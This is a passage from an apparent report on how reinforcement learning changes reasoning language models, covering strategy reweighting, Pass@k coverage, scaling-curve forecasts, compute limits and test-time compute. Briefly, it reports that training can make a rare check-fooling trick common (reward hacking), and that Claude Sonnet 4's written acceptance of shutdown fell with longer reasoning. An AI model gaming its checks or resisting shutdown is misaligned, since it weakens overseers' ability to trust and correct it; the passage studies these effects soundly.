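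Starting conditions also explain some of the conflict. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at Pass@128 only when pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the training problems lay at the edge of what the model could do. The first condition does not hold for the standard mathematics and coding tests that Yue and colleagues mostly used. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32. When the model had first learned to imitate worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved Pass@1 but did little for coverage.

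Averages also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. As training went on, the losses offset more of the gains.

Research on the models' internal workings has not settled whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning abilities or draws on existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning rose from about zero early in training to clearly positive by the end, and treats them as newly built. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that most of the gain in its experiments came from choosing better among patterns learned in pre-training, and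 found no new patterns. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the models' outputs but not how they represent arithmetic errors internally. The 13 features are the strongest evidence here that training creates something new, but the near-zero measurements may again mean that the features were present early on but too faint to detect.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

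Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked directly at the methods a model uses. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. For each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, they collected 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model. Another language model sorted the answers by "reasoning route", the main idea used to reach the conclusion. Trying every case and simplifying the algebra count as different routes, but two versions of the same algebra count as one.

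Training reduced the average number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model's answers used three methods, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

Of the trained model's 3,840 answers, 487 (12.7%) used a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search. The base model may already have used these routes before training, but too rarely to show up in 16 answers. A route that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missed, and a route that it uses 17% of the time still has a 5% chance. A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain some routes absent from the first.

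To explain the shift, Cheng and colleagues propose a model with two stages. Given a problem x, the language model first chooses a strategy z and then carries it out:

P(success on x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(right answer | x, z)

The sum is over the strategies that can solve x. In the mathematical analysis, training favours the strategies that worked on similar training problems and keeps those with the most support, in the same proportions to one another as in the base model.

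Suppose a base model tackles a type of problem by algebra 60% of the time, by trying all cases 30% and by drawing a diagram 10%. Training adds no new strategy, but it stops the model from trying all cases and keeps the other two strategies in the same proportion, so the shares become 86% for algebra and 14% for diagrams. If the model always carries out its strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 10% to 14% on a problem that only a diagram can solve, and falls from 30% to zero on a problem that only trying all cases can solve.

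Two models can respond to the same data in opposite ways because the result depends on what each base model already tended to do. Cheng and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same mathematics training as Qwen. On ToolUse, which tests whether a model can call software tools in an exact format, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. On the planning test ACPBench, Qwen rose from 54.3% to 66.1% and Gemma fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. Both models had improved at mathematics, so that improvement did not predict whether their other scores would rise or fall.

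Some of the losses had little to do with reasoning ability. When asked for five facts about axolotls, the Qwen base model made one correct tool call and stopped. The trained model made the same call, then invented further exchanges and repeated itself, so the grader marked it wrong.

### Why coverage depends on problems solved about once in N attempts

Coverage also rose in some cases and fell in others. The table gives some of Cheng and colleagues' results before and after training on mathematics. In BoxNet, a planning task, the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

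| Test | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 77% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 67% → 60% |

Pass@1 does not predict Pass@1024 here, because a model that solves a problem with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of at least one success in N attempts. With 1,024 attempts, that chance is about 10% for a problem the model solves 0.01% of the time, 64% at a success rate of 0.1%, and practically 100% at 1%. Training that lifts a problem's success rate from 1% to 90% therefore raises Pass@1 a great deal without visibly changing Pass@1024. Only problems with success rates near 1/N, about 0.1% in this case, can change Pass@1024 much.

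Cheng and colleagues state this as a two-part theorem, assuming that an answer succeeds whenever its strategy is valid. Let α be a fraction of the problems in a benchmark. Coverage falls by more than α/2 if training removes every valid strategy for at least a fraction α of the problems, and the base model's success rate was below ln(4/α)/N on at most a fraction α/4. Coverage rises by more than α/4 if the base model's success rate was at most 1/(4N) on at least a fraction α of the problems, and the trained model's success rate is below ln(4/α)/N on at most a fraction α/4.

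With N = 1,024 and α = 20%, the two thresholds are 0.29% and 0.024%. If a fifth of the problems started at or below 0.024% and at most a twentieth are still below 0.29% after training, coverage must rise by more than 5 percentage points. The theorem assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it proves that reweighting alone can widen or narrow coverage, but not that reweighting is all that happens in real models.

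The BoxNet results fit the second part. On one puzzle, Gemma failed all 1,024 times before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards. In total, it learned to solve 14 puzzles that it had always failed before, but it became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve, which is why its Pass@1 fell.

The AIME changes are much weaker evidence. Each contest has 30 questions, and Qwen's coverage changed by only two questions in each year. In 1,024 attempts at each of the two questions lost in 2024, the base model had been right three times on one and once on the other. One of the two questions gained in 2025 was answered correctly only once. With this many attempts, a model can also get answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand blind guesses would include the right answer about 63% of the time. Some of the coverage that base models appear to lose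 in training may therefore have come from guessing rather than reasoning.

Other losses are real. After Qwen was trained on mathematics and code together, it failed all 1,024 attempts at a programming problem because every program it wrote was too slow. The base model had solved the same problem 375 times. An evaluator who tested only the trained model would have reason to think Qwen couldn't solve this kind of problem.

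### A strategy used once in 10,000 answers

If a base model uses a strategy once in 10,000 answers, whatever the problem, an evaluator who reads 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Cheng and colleagues generated 8,192 answers in each training step, 16 for each of 512 problems, and DeepSeek generated the same number at a time for R1-Zero. A batch of that size will contain the strategy 0.8 times on average, and training can reinforce it whenever it succeeds where most other attempts at the same problem fail.

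| How often the base model uses the strategy | Chance of appearing in 100 answers | Average uses in one step | Average uses in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 8 | 1,638 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.8 | 164 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.008 | 1.6 |

These figures are for a strategy that stays equally frequent throughout training and is useful on many problems. If it helped with only one problem, the model would have only 16 chances to use it each time that problem came up.

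One success may not be enough for the strategy to take hold. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in very small language models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. When the right action was rare, each run either learned it everywhere or did not learn it at all. The expected number of groups in which the action would win was the best predictor of the outcome, and at about 35 such groups a run had an even chance of learning it. If the same threshold held for the large models in the example, a strategy used once in 10,000 answers would reach it after about 43 steps, and one used once in a million would almost certainly be lost. But the threshold changed with model size and training settings, so the 43 steps are only an illustration.

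A strategy that does take hold can spread quickly. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls this "tail reweighting" and warns that people easily mistake it for a new capability. If training includes a penalty of strength β for departing from the base model, and runs until it settles, then

new odds = old odds × exp(Δr / β)

where Δr is the strategy's advantage in average reward over the alternative. With β = 0.1 and an advantage of 0.5, a strategy that starts at 1 in 10,000 ends at about 1.5%. With an advantage of 1, it ends at about 69%. A modest change in how well a strategy works can thus decide whether the trained model hardly ever uses it or uses it most of the time.

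Reinforcement learning rewards any answer the check accepts, so a rare trick that fools the check can become common during training. An evaluator who has read 100 honest answers from a base model therefore can't rule out that the trained model will cheat.

A test in which a behaviour never appears still puts an upper limit on how often it occurs. If the behaviour is absent from n independent answers, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 answers and 0.29% for 1,024. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 strategy at least once, an evaluator would need about 30,000 answers, and a person or a program would then have to recognise it. Repeated sampling to answer a user's question is different, because a single good answer is enough.

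Sampling more answers won't help if the prompt keeps the model from using an ability it has. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it solved 69% of the problems when given only the question, but none when they used the prompt format that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A developer who started reinforcement learning with that format would see the score climb from zero and might think that the training had taught the model mathematics.

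Partial scores can show progress that all-or-nothing scores miss. But on the factory puzzles, partial scores rose both on the family that Sun and colleagues' model mastered and on the harder family that it never solved, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict which family the model would master.

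## How well small reinforcement-learning runs predict large ones

A model can fail at a family of problems for hundreds of training steps and then master it, as happened with the factory puzzles. The average score over a thousand varied problems usually rises much more smoothly. If developers can fit a scaling curve to that average during a cheap run, they can estimate how well an expensive run would score, or which of several training recipes is worth the money.

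### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the chips used to train AI. They describe the progress of a run with the formula

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the model's average pass rate at that point. R0 is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited training. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the score climbs. A model needs nine times Cmid to make 90% of its gain when B = 1, and three times Cmid when B = 2.

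The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so researchers call it a sigmoid. Forecasts of pre-training usually use a power law instead, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted this power law to their longest run. With data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling dropped to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the actual score levelled off near 0.65.

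### The run to 100,000 GPU-hours

For that run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection and tested the model on each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. They then fitted a sigmoid to the scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 because scores climb quickly during the first pass through the problems and only later follow the curve. The sigmoid closely matched the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, a fit up to 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000.

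These tests were easier than the large numbers suggest. According to the fitted values (B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909), the 8-billion-parameter model had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach about 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about three percentage points to the pass rate. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when the fit ended. The forecasts correctly predicted that the scores would flatten out, which the power law had missed, but the ceilings they had to locate were not far above the latest measurements.

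How predictable a run is also depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues wanted one that would behave predictably, and they built ScaleRL by combining existing methods that had scaled well in smaller experiments. By contrast, a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and the study's own starting recipe lasted only about 3,500. Runs that used another training formula, GSPO, sometimes collapsed midway. Restarting from an earlier saved version worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout.

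A sigmoid fitted before training becomes unstable can't predict the instability, but the share of answers cut off at the length limit can warn of it. Training usually became unstable when this share reached 10–15%. With ScaleRL on the smaller model, this share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the forecast covered only similar mathematics. Scores on the AIME competition rose along with the pass rate. But when Khatri and colleagues used small batches, meaning fewer answers per update, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while the pass rate on the 1,000 problems kept rising. A developer tracking only those problems would have missed the stall.

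### Recipes that change places

The curve is most useful for choosing between recipes, because the recipe that scores higher in a short run may have the lower ceiling. For example, suppose two hypothetical recipes both have R0 = 0.2 and B = 1. Recipe X has A = 0.50 and Cmid = 1,000, so it improves quickly but levels off early. Recipe Y has A = 0.65 and Cmid = 3,000.

| Compute | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
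|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 3,000 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

A developer who compared them at 1,000 GPU-hours and chose the leader would end up 14 points worse off at 100,000.

When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, the fitted Cmid rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, so the model learned much more slowly, but its ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 had nearly the same effect. The difference between the ceilings is small, though. From three runs of the same recipe, the researchers estimated the error in a fitted ceiling at about ±0.02, so forecasters can't reliably rank recipes whose ceilings are only 0.02 or 0.03 apart.

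The effect of one change can also depend on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. It made little difference in the finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, although it helped again with Scout. Adding up the gains from separate small experiments would therefore have overestimated the combined recipe's performance.

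### A straight line or a bend?

Some researchers fit a simpler formula, in which the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R0 + b · ln(C/Cref)

Here b sets the slope and Cref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Each doubling of compute adds about 0.69b to the score, with no ceiling.

Over a short range, this log-linear curve can be almost identical to a sigmoid, since a small enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight. For recipe Y, the tangent to the sigmoid at its midpoint has b = 0.1125.

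| Compute | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3,000 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 300,000 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

A forecaster with slightly noisy data from only 1,500 to 6,000 GPU-hours could not tell which curve was right. At 300,000 GPU-hours the curves differ by almost 30 points, and the straight line eventually passes 100%.

Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps of two Qwen3-14B-Base training runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They then continued each run to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened and the sigmoid predicted it better. The runs had the same base model and settings, so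 a forecaster who chose the curve that best predicted one run would have chosen the wrong curve for the other.

Predictions up to about twice the fitted compute were still good for the mathematics benchmarks and for the average of all five benchmarks, but they were less reliable for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and ACPBench, a planning benchmark.

The ceilings were much less certain than the near-term scores. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. For the mathematics run on the same benchmark, the model was scoring about 35%, but the fitted sigmoid had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value they allowed, and a midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away. A sigmoid fitted to a run that has not begun to flatten can have almost any ceiling, so a close fit to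 the existing data does not make the ceiling more believable.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from their mathematical model of how training shifts a language model between strategies. In the derivation, each formula is an approximation that gets worse as the range of compute widens. This helps explain why such different curves both fit well, but it gives no reason to trust either far beyond the data.

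### From small models to larger ones

So far the small run and the large run have involved the same model. A developer may also want to know how a model will respond to reinforcement learning before training one of that size at all. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured L, the share of 500 held-out mathematics problems that a model got wrong, and fitted

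ln L = −k · ln C + E

where E sets the level and k is how efficiently the model learns. If k were 0.1, doubling the compute would cut the failure rate by about 7%, for example from 50% to 46.7%. They found that k grows with the number of parameters N but approaches a limit:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

A model with N0 parameters has half the maximum efficiency. Tan and colleagues fitted this formula to the models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted k for the 72-billion-parameter model. The same formulas fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Gains in efficiency shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because a smaller model gets more training steps on the same budget.

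This result is in tension with the ceilings. In terms of the pass rate, the formula becomes R = 1 − D/C^k, which is the power law with its ceiling fixed at 100%. Khatri and colleagues' longest run levelled off near 65%, so a curve of this kind would have failed there. Tan and colleagues fitted the stretch of training in which scores were still rising fast, and the formula may work well in that stretch without being useful for predicting where the rise will end.

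The forecasts also hold only for mathematics. Training improved results on other mathematics tests, both easy and hard, but hardly helped with programming or science questions, and the larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

The base model's pre-training also affects the curve. This is hard to study in ordinary language models because repeating both pre-training and reinforcement learning many times costs too much. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained small language models, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on the moves of human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding the models only when every move in the solution was right.

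Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, lower pre-training loss went with higher scores after reinforcement learning. This link grew stronger with more reinforcement learning (the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99), and at high budgets it was tighter than the link between loss and the score before reinforcement learning began. More pre-training data also made the models improve faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of the number of tokens. Shen and colleagues combined the two effects in one formula:

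R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log10 C − log10 Cref)

In this formula, L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pre-training tokens. Cref is now a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning, f(L) is the score at that amount, and g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. When the researchers left one run out of the fit, the formula predicted that run's score well from its measured pre-training loss.

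If the pattern holds for large models, a developer who tries reinforcement learning on a half-trained base model will underestimate the finished model, which will have both a higher score and a steeper slope. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters, saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pre-training. This model is still far smaller than the ones developers most want to forecast.

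The formula is a straight line because most of the runs were too short to show a ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter model's runs were long enough to fit a sigmoid properly. On easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already near the maximum score, the measured slopes shrank and the pattern no longer held. The formula describes Pass@1, not coverage. Coverage, measured by Pass@16, hardly changed during reinforcement learning in the larger models, and spending the same compute on more pre-training often raised it more.

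### What a smooth average hides

A model's average score can rise smoothly even if its success on each problem changes abruptly. Suppose a model always fails each of 900 problems until some point in training and always solves it afterwards. If these points are spread evenly over the logarithm of compute between 100 and 100,000 GPU-hours, then 300 problems become solvable with each tenfold increase, and the average plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line. A forecaster could extrapolate that line to predict that 300 more problems will become solvable between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. The line doesn't show which ones, because it would look the same if the problems became solvable in a different order.

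In practice, averages also combine gains with losses. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code, which raised its Pass@1 on CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems, from 19.7% to 31.6%. Yet the trained model never solved 22 problems that the base model had solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. It did solve 12 that the base model had always failed, including one about switching on a row of lamps in as few moves as possible, which it solved 74 times. Because the trained model solved so few new problems, most of the rise in Pass@1 must have come from greater reliability on problems that the base model could already solve.

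The chess models make individual problems easier to study because each position has one correct move and researchers can calculate the model's probability of choosing it. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Both effects grew with difficulty, so a modest change in the average on hard puzzles can hide large changes in opposite directions.

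Sometimes the average is erratic and another score is easier to extrapolate. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that researchers at Google DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning, at widely different training budgets, to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents are not language models. The usual measure is the average return, the points an agent collects per game. It rose unevenly because game designers do not award points in proportion to how much an agent has learned.

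Zheng and colleagues therefore converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Two agents separately play the same 1,024 versions of a game, and the one that scores more points in a version wins that match. The ratings are calculated from win rates, so the margin of victory doesn't affect them. Elo rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with ten times the compute of another wins about 80% of their matches.

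Lines fitted to the smaller runs predicted Elo well at ten times the compute, with errors of about six percentage points in the win rate. At a hundred times the compute, both forecasts were about 80 Elo points too high, so the agents performed only as well as the lines had predicted for slightly less than half the compute they used. Forecasts of average return were much less accurate, and in Craftax a straight line did not fit even the existing data.

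The smoother score is less informative about what an agent can do. An Elo of 2,186 in Craftax shows how an agent compares with the others in the experiment, but not whether it can find its way into a dungeon. A developer who needs to know whether a model can do a particular task would have to translate the forecast back into performance on that task, which would bring back the irregularities.

The smooth trend in Craftax also hid a reversal. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations of training compute, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents first learned to fight enemies and then switched to entering the dungeon, which did not require fighting. An agent that swaps one skill for another does not need a larger network, and the smaller one got more practice for the same compute. A test at the middle budget alone would have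 favored the smaller network, which did worse at the largest budget.

### Limits on growth in training compute

Even a perfect curve predicts only how well a model would perform with a given amount of compute, not how much compute developers will use. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute for reinforcement learning could not keep growing as fast as it had. OpenAI had used ten times as much of it to train o3 as it had used for o1 four months earlier, while total compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning could outpace that growth while it was a small part of the total, but once it became a large part, it could grow only as fast as the total did.

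Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of the compute used in the largest training runs and grows tenfold every four months, while the largest runs grow fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning would catch up in about ten months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the largest runs, so a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four. If scores follow the log-linear curve, the same gain would then take five times as long. Epoch AI expected this slowdown within a year or so if the largest runs used less than about a thousand times as much compute as reinforcement learning.

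The starting level of reinforcement-learning compute was uncertain. Epoch AI relied on an estimate that reinforcement learning for R1 took about 20% as much compute as pre-training its base model. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. The two figures describe different runs, but the lower one would leave more room for reinforcement-learning compute to grow.

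Some developers may since have used up that room. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that the leading laboratories are intent on increasing compute for reinforcement learning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the developer of the coding tool Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. This is a second-hand account of one company, and the base model may have been much smaller than the largest ones.

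The limit on total compute can move as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can still increase their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Within a few years, their share may be so large that their growth depends on how many chips manufacturers produce. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and may reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to maintain that growth rate.

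Laboratories also need compute to find out which recipes and problems work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the final run was a small part of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. This supports a concern in the 2025 analysis that the full cost of a reasoning model could be far higher than the cost of its main training run. Another concern, a shortage of suitable problems, is less pressing in mathematics because Tan and colleagues could reuse the same problems up to 25 times without clearly hurting performance, though the model began to overfit at 100 times.

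Better methods could partly make up for slower growth in compute, since a recipe with a lower Cmid reaches the same score with less compute. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI judges that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, but says there is little data on how it scales. A forecaster who assumes the next model will improve with compute only as fast as OpenAI's early reasoning models did could therefore underestimate it, even after correctly predicting how much compute its developer will have.

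## What changes when a model thinks longer, tries more often or searches

A developer can raise a model's scores without further training by giving it more test-time compute. The model can use this compute to reason for longer, make more attempts, or run a search that drops weak lines of reasoning and extends promising ones. These methods help with different problems, so a curve of score against compute for one method is a poor guide to the others.

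### What a longer chain of thought adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that produce each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. The work inside a layer happens in parallel, so a model that answers immediately takes no more sequential steps on a hard question than on an easy one. If it writes a chain of thought, each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

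Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the problems a transformer can solve by generating intermediate tokens depend on how the number of those tokens grows with the length n of the input.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Little more than with none |
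| About n | Any finite-state machine, for example following five cups through a long series of swaps |
| About n² | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

The limits on short chains depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer, and show that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them. Still, these results help explain why DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers without a chain of thought, while R1, built on the same base, could add more than 100 with one.

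Repeated short attempts can't replace a long chain of dependent steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Several people could share the work on an easy puzzle, because many blanks can be filled in independently, but extra people don't help with a hard one, where each blank depends on others. Similarly, a hundred attempts of 1,000 tokens use as many tokens in total as one attempt of 100,000, but if a solution takes 50,000 dependent steps, the short attempts can reach it only by luck.

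### Is there a shortcut to the result?

For some systems, it seems impossible to find out where a long computation ends without working through the steps in between. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells, each on or off, in which eight simple rules set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, and no known method can, in general, find a cell's state many steps later without computing the steps in order. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) calls a system computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, and discusses a conjecture by the physicist Stephen Wolfram that most systems are like this.

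In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model correctly carry out all 1,857 rules of a simple universal computer, one that can run any algorithm. The model ran with randomness switched off and used its growing text as memory. It follows that no general method can tell from a prompt whether a model with unlimited text will ever stop. Such a method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

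This makes Sutskever's claim more precise, but the argument concerns the worst case, and a model answering an ordinary question is not simulating an arbitrary computer. Liu and colleagues add that a problem with no general shortcut may still have one for most cases that arise in practice, or may have an approximate answer that is good enough. The argument also rules out only predictions that are faster than running the model. A developer who has the model can run it, though if its outputs are sampled randomly, the next run may differ.

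Predictions of averages avoid most of this problem. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied all 256 of the simplest systems of Rule 110's kind. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some detail, and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks directly. They found one for 240 of the systems. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random, but if each block of three cells counts as on only when all three are on, a much simpler rule predicts the blocks exactly. Rule 110 also had predictable features, though they were trivial.

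A benchmark score can be predictable even when individual answers are not, because it averages over many questions. If a model has an even chance on each of 1,000 independent questions, nobody can predict which ones it will get right, but its score will fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. The forecaster still has to know that the chance is 50%. If the model is about to think ten times longer than it has in any test, the forecaster has to extrapolate that chance from shorter runs, and the trend may change.

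### When longer thinking helps and when it hurts

OpenAI published the first curves of accuracy against test-time compute in September 2024, when it announced o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. On the AIME mathematics competition, o1's accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. With one answer per question, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 contest, against 12% for GPT-4o. These results made it natural to expect that more thinking would improve answers on every kind of task.

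In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In one set-up, they asked for more or less thinking and set a token budget. In the other, they left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

The simplest task was to count two things, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. With five mathematical distractions, R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was mostly unaffected by the distractions, but when a trivial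 question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, it tended to apply the complicated textbook solution. It did better when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

In a second task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best (correlation 0.73), but with more reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this. The third task used logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives where or does what. The longest answers were less accurate than the shortest, as models tried every configuration and expressed doubt about sound deductions. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, the results were mixed, and some models improved.

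The fourth group of tests concerned safety, and one asked the model whether it objected to being switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% without reasoning to 47% with the most reasoning. Its longer answers often described a reluctance to be shut down while questioning whether that reluctance was real or simulated. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it hardly changed. The test measured what a model writes in reply to a question, so it does not show that the model would resist a shutdown. On most of the other safety tests, the trends were flat or noisy.

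Gema and colleagues describe five ways reasoning can fail as it gets longer: models get distracted by irrelevant material, fixate on familiar framings, shift from sensible assumptions to spurious correlations, lose focus in long deductions, and show worrying behaviour more strongly. They built these tasks to expose failures, so the results are weak evidence of how common such failures are. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did no harm. Forecasting is difficult because whether longer reasoning helps or hurts can depend on both the task and the model, and rising AIME scores would not have revealed any of these declines.

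Extra tokens also can't supply a fact that a model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions. More thinking did not consistently improve accuracy and often produced more false answers. When false answers became rarer, it was largely because the model declined to answer more often.

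### Are short answers better?

Other research compares long and short answers to the same questions. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average, and that pushing a model to continue raises accuracy at first but then leads to repetition and errors. It also describes a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues, who found that correct answers were often shorter than wrong ones. Models lengthened their answers mainly by revising what they had written, and the number of times they wrote "wait" grew in proportion to length. Sometimes a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

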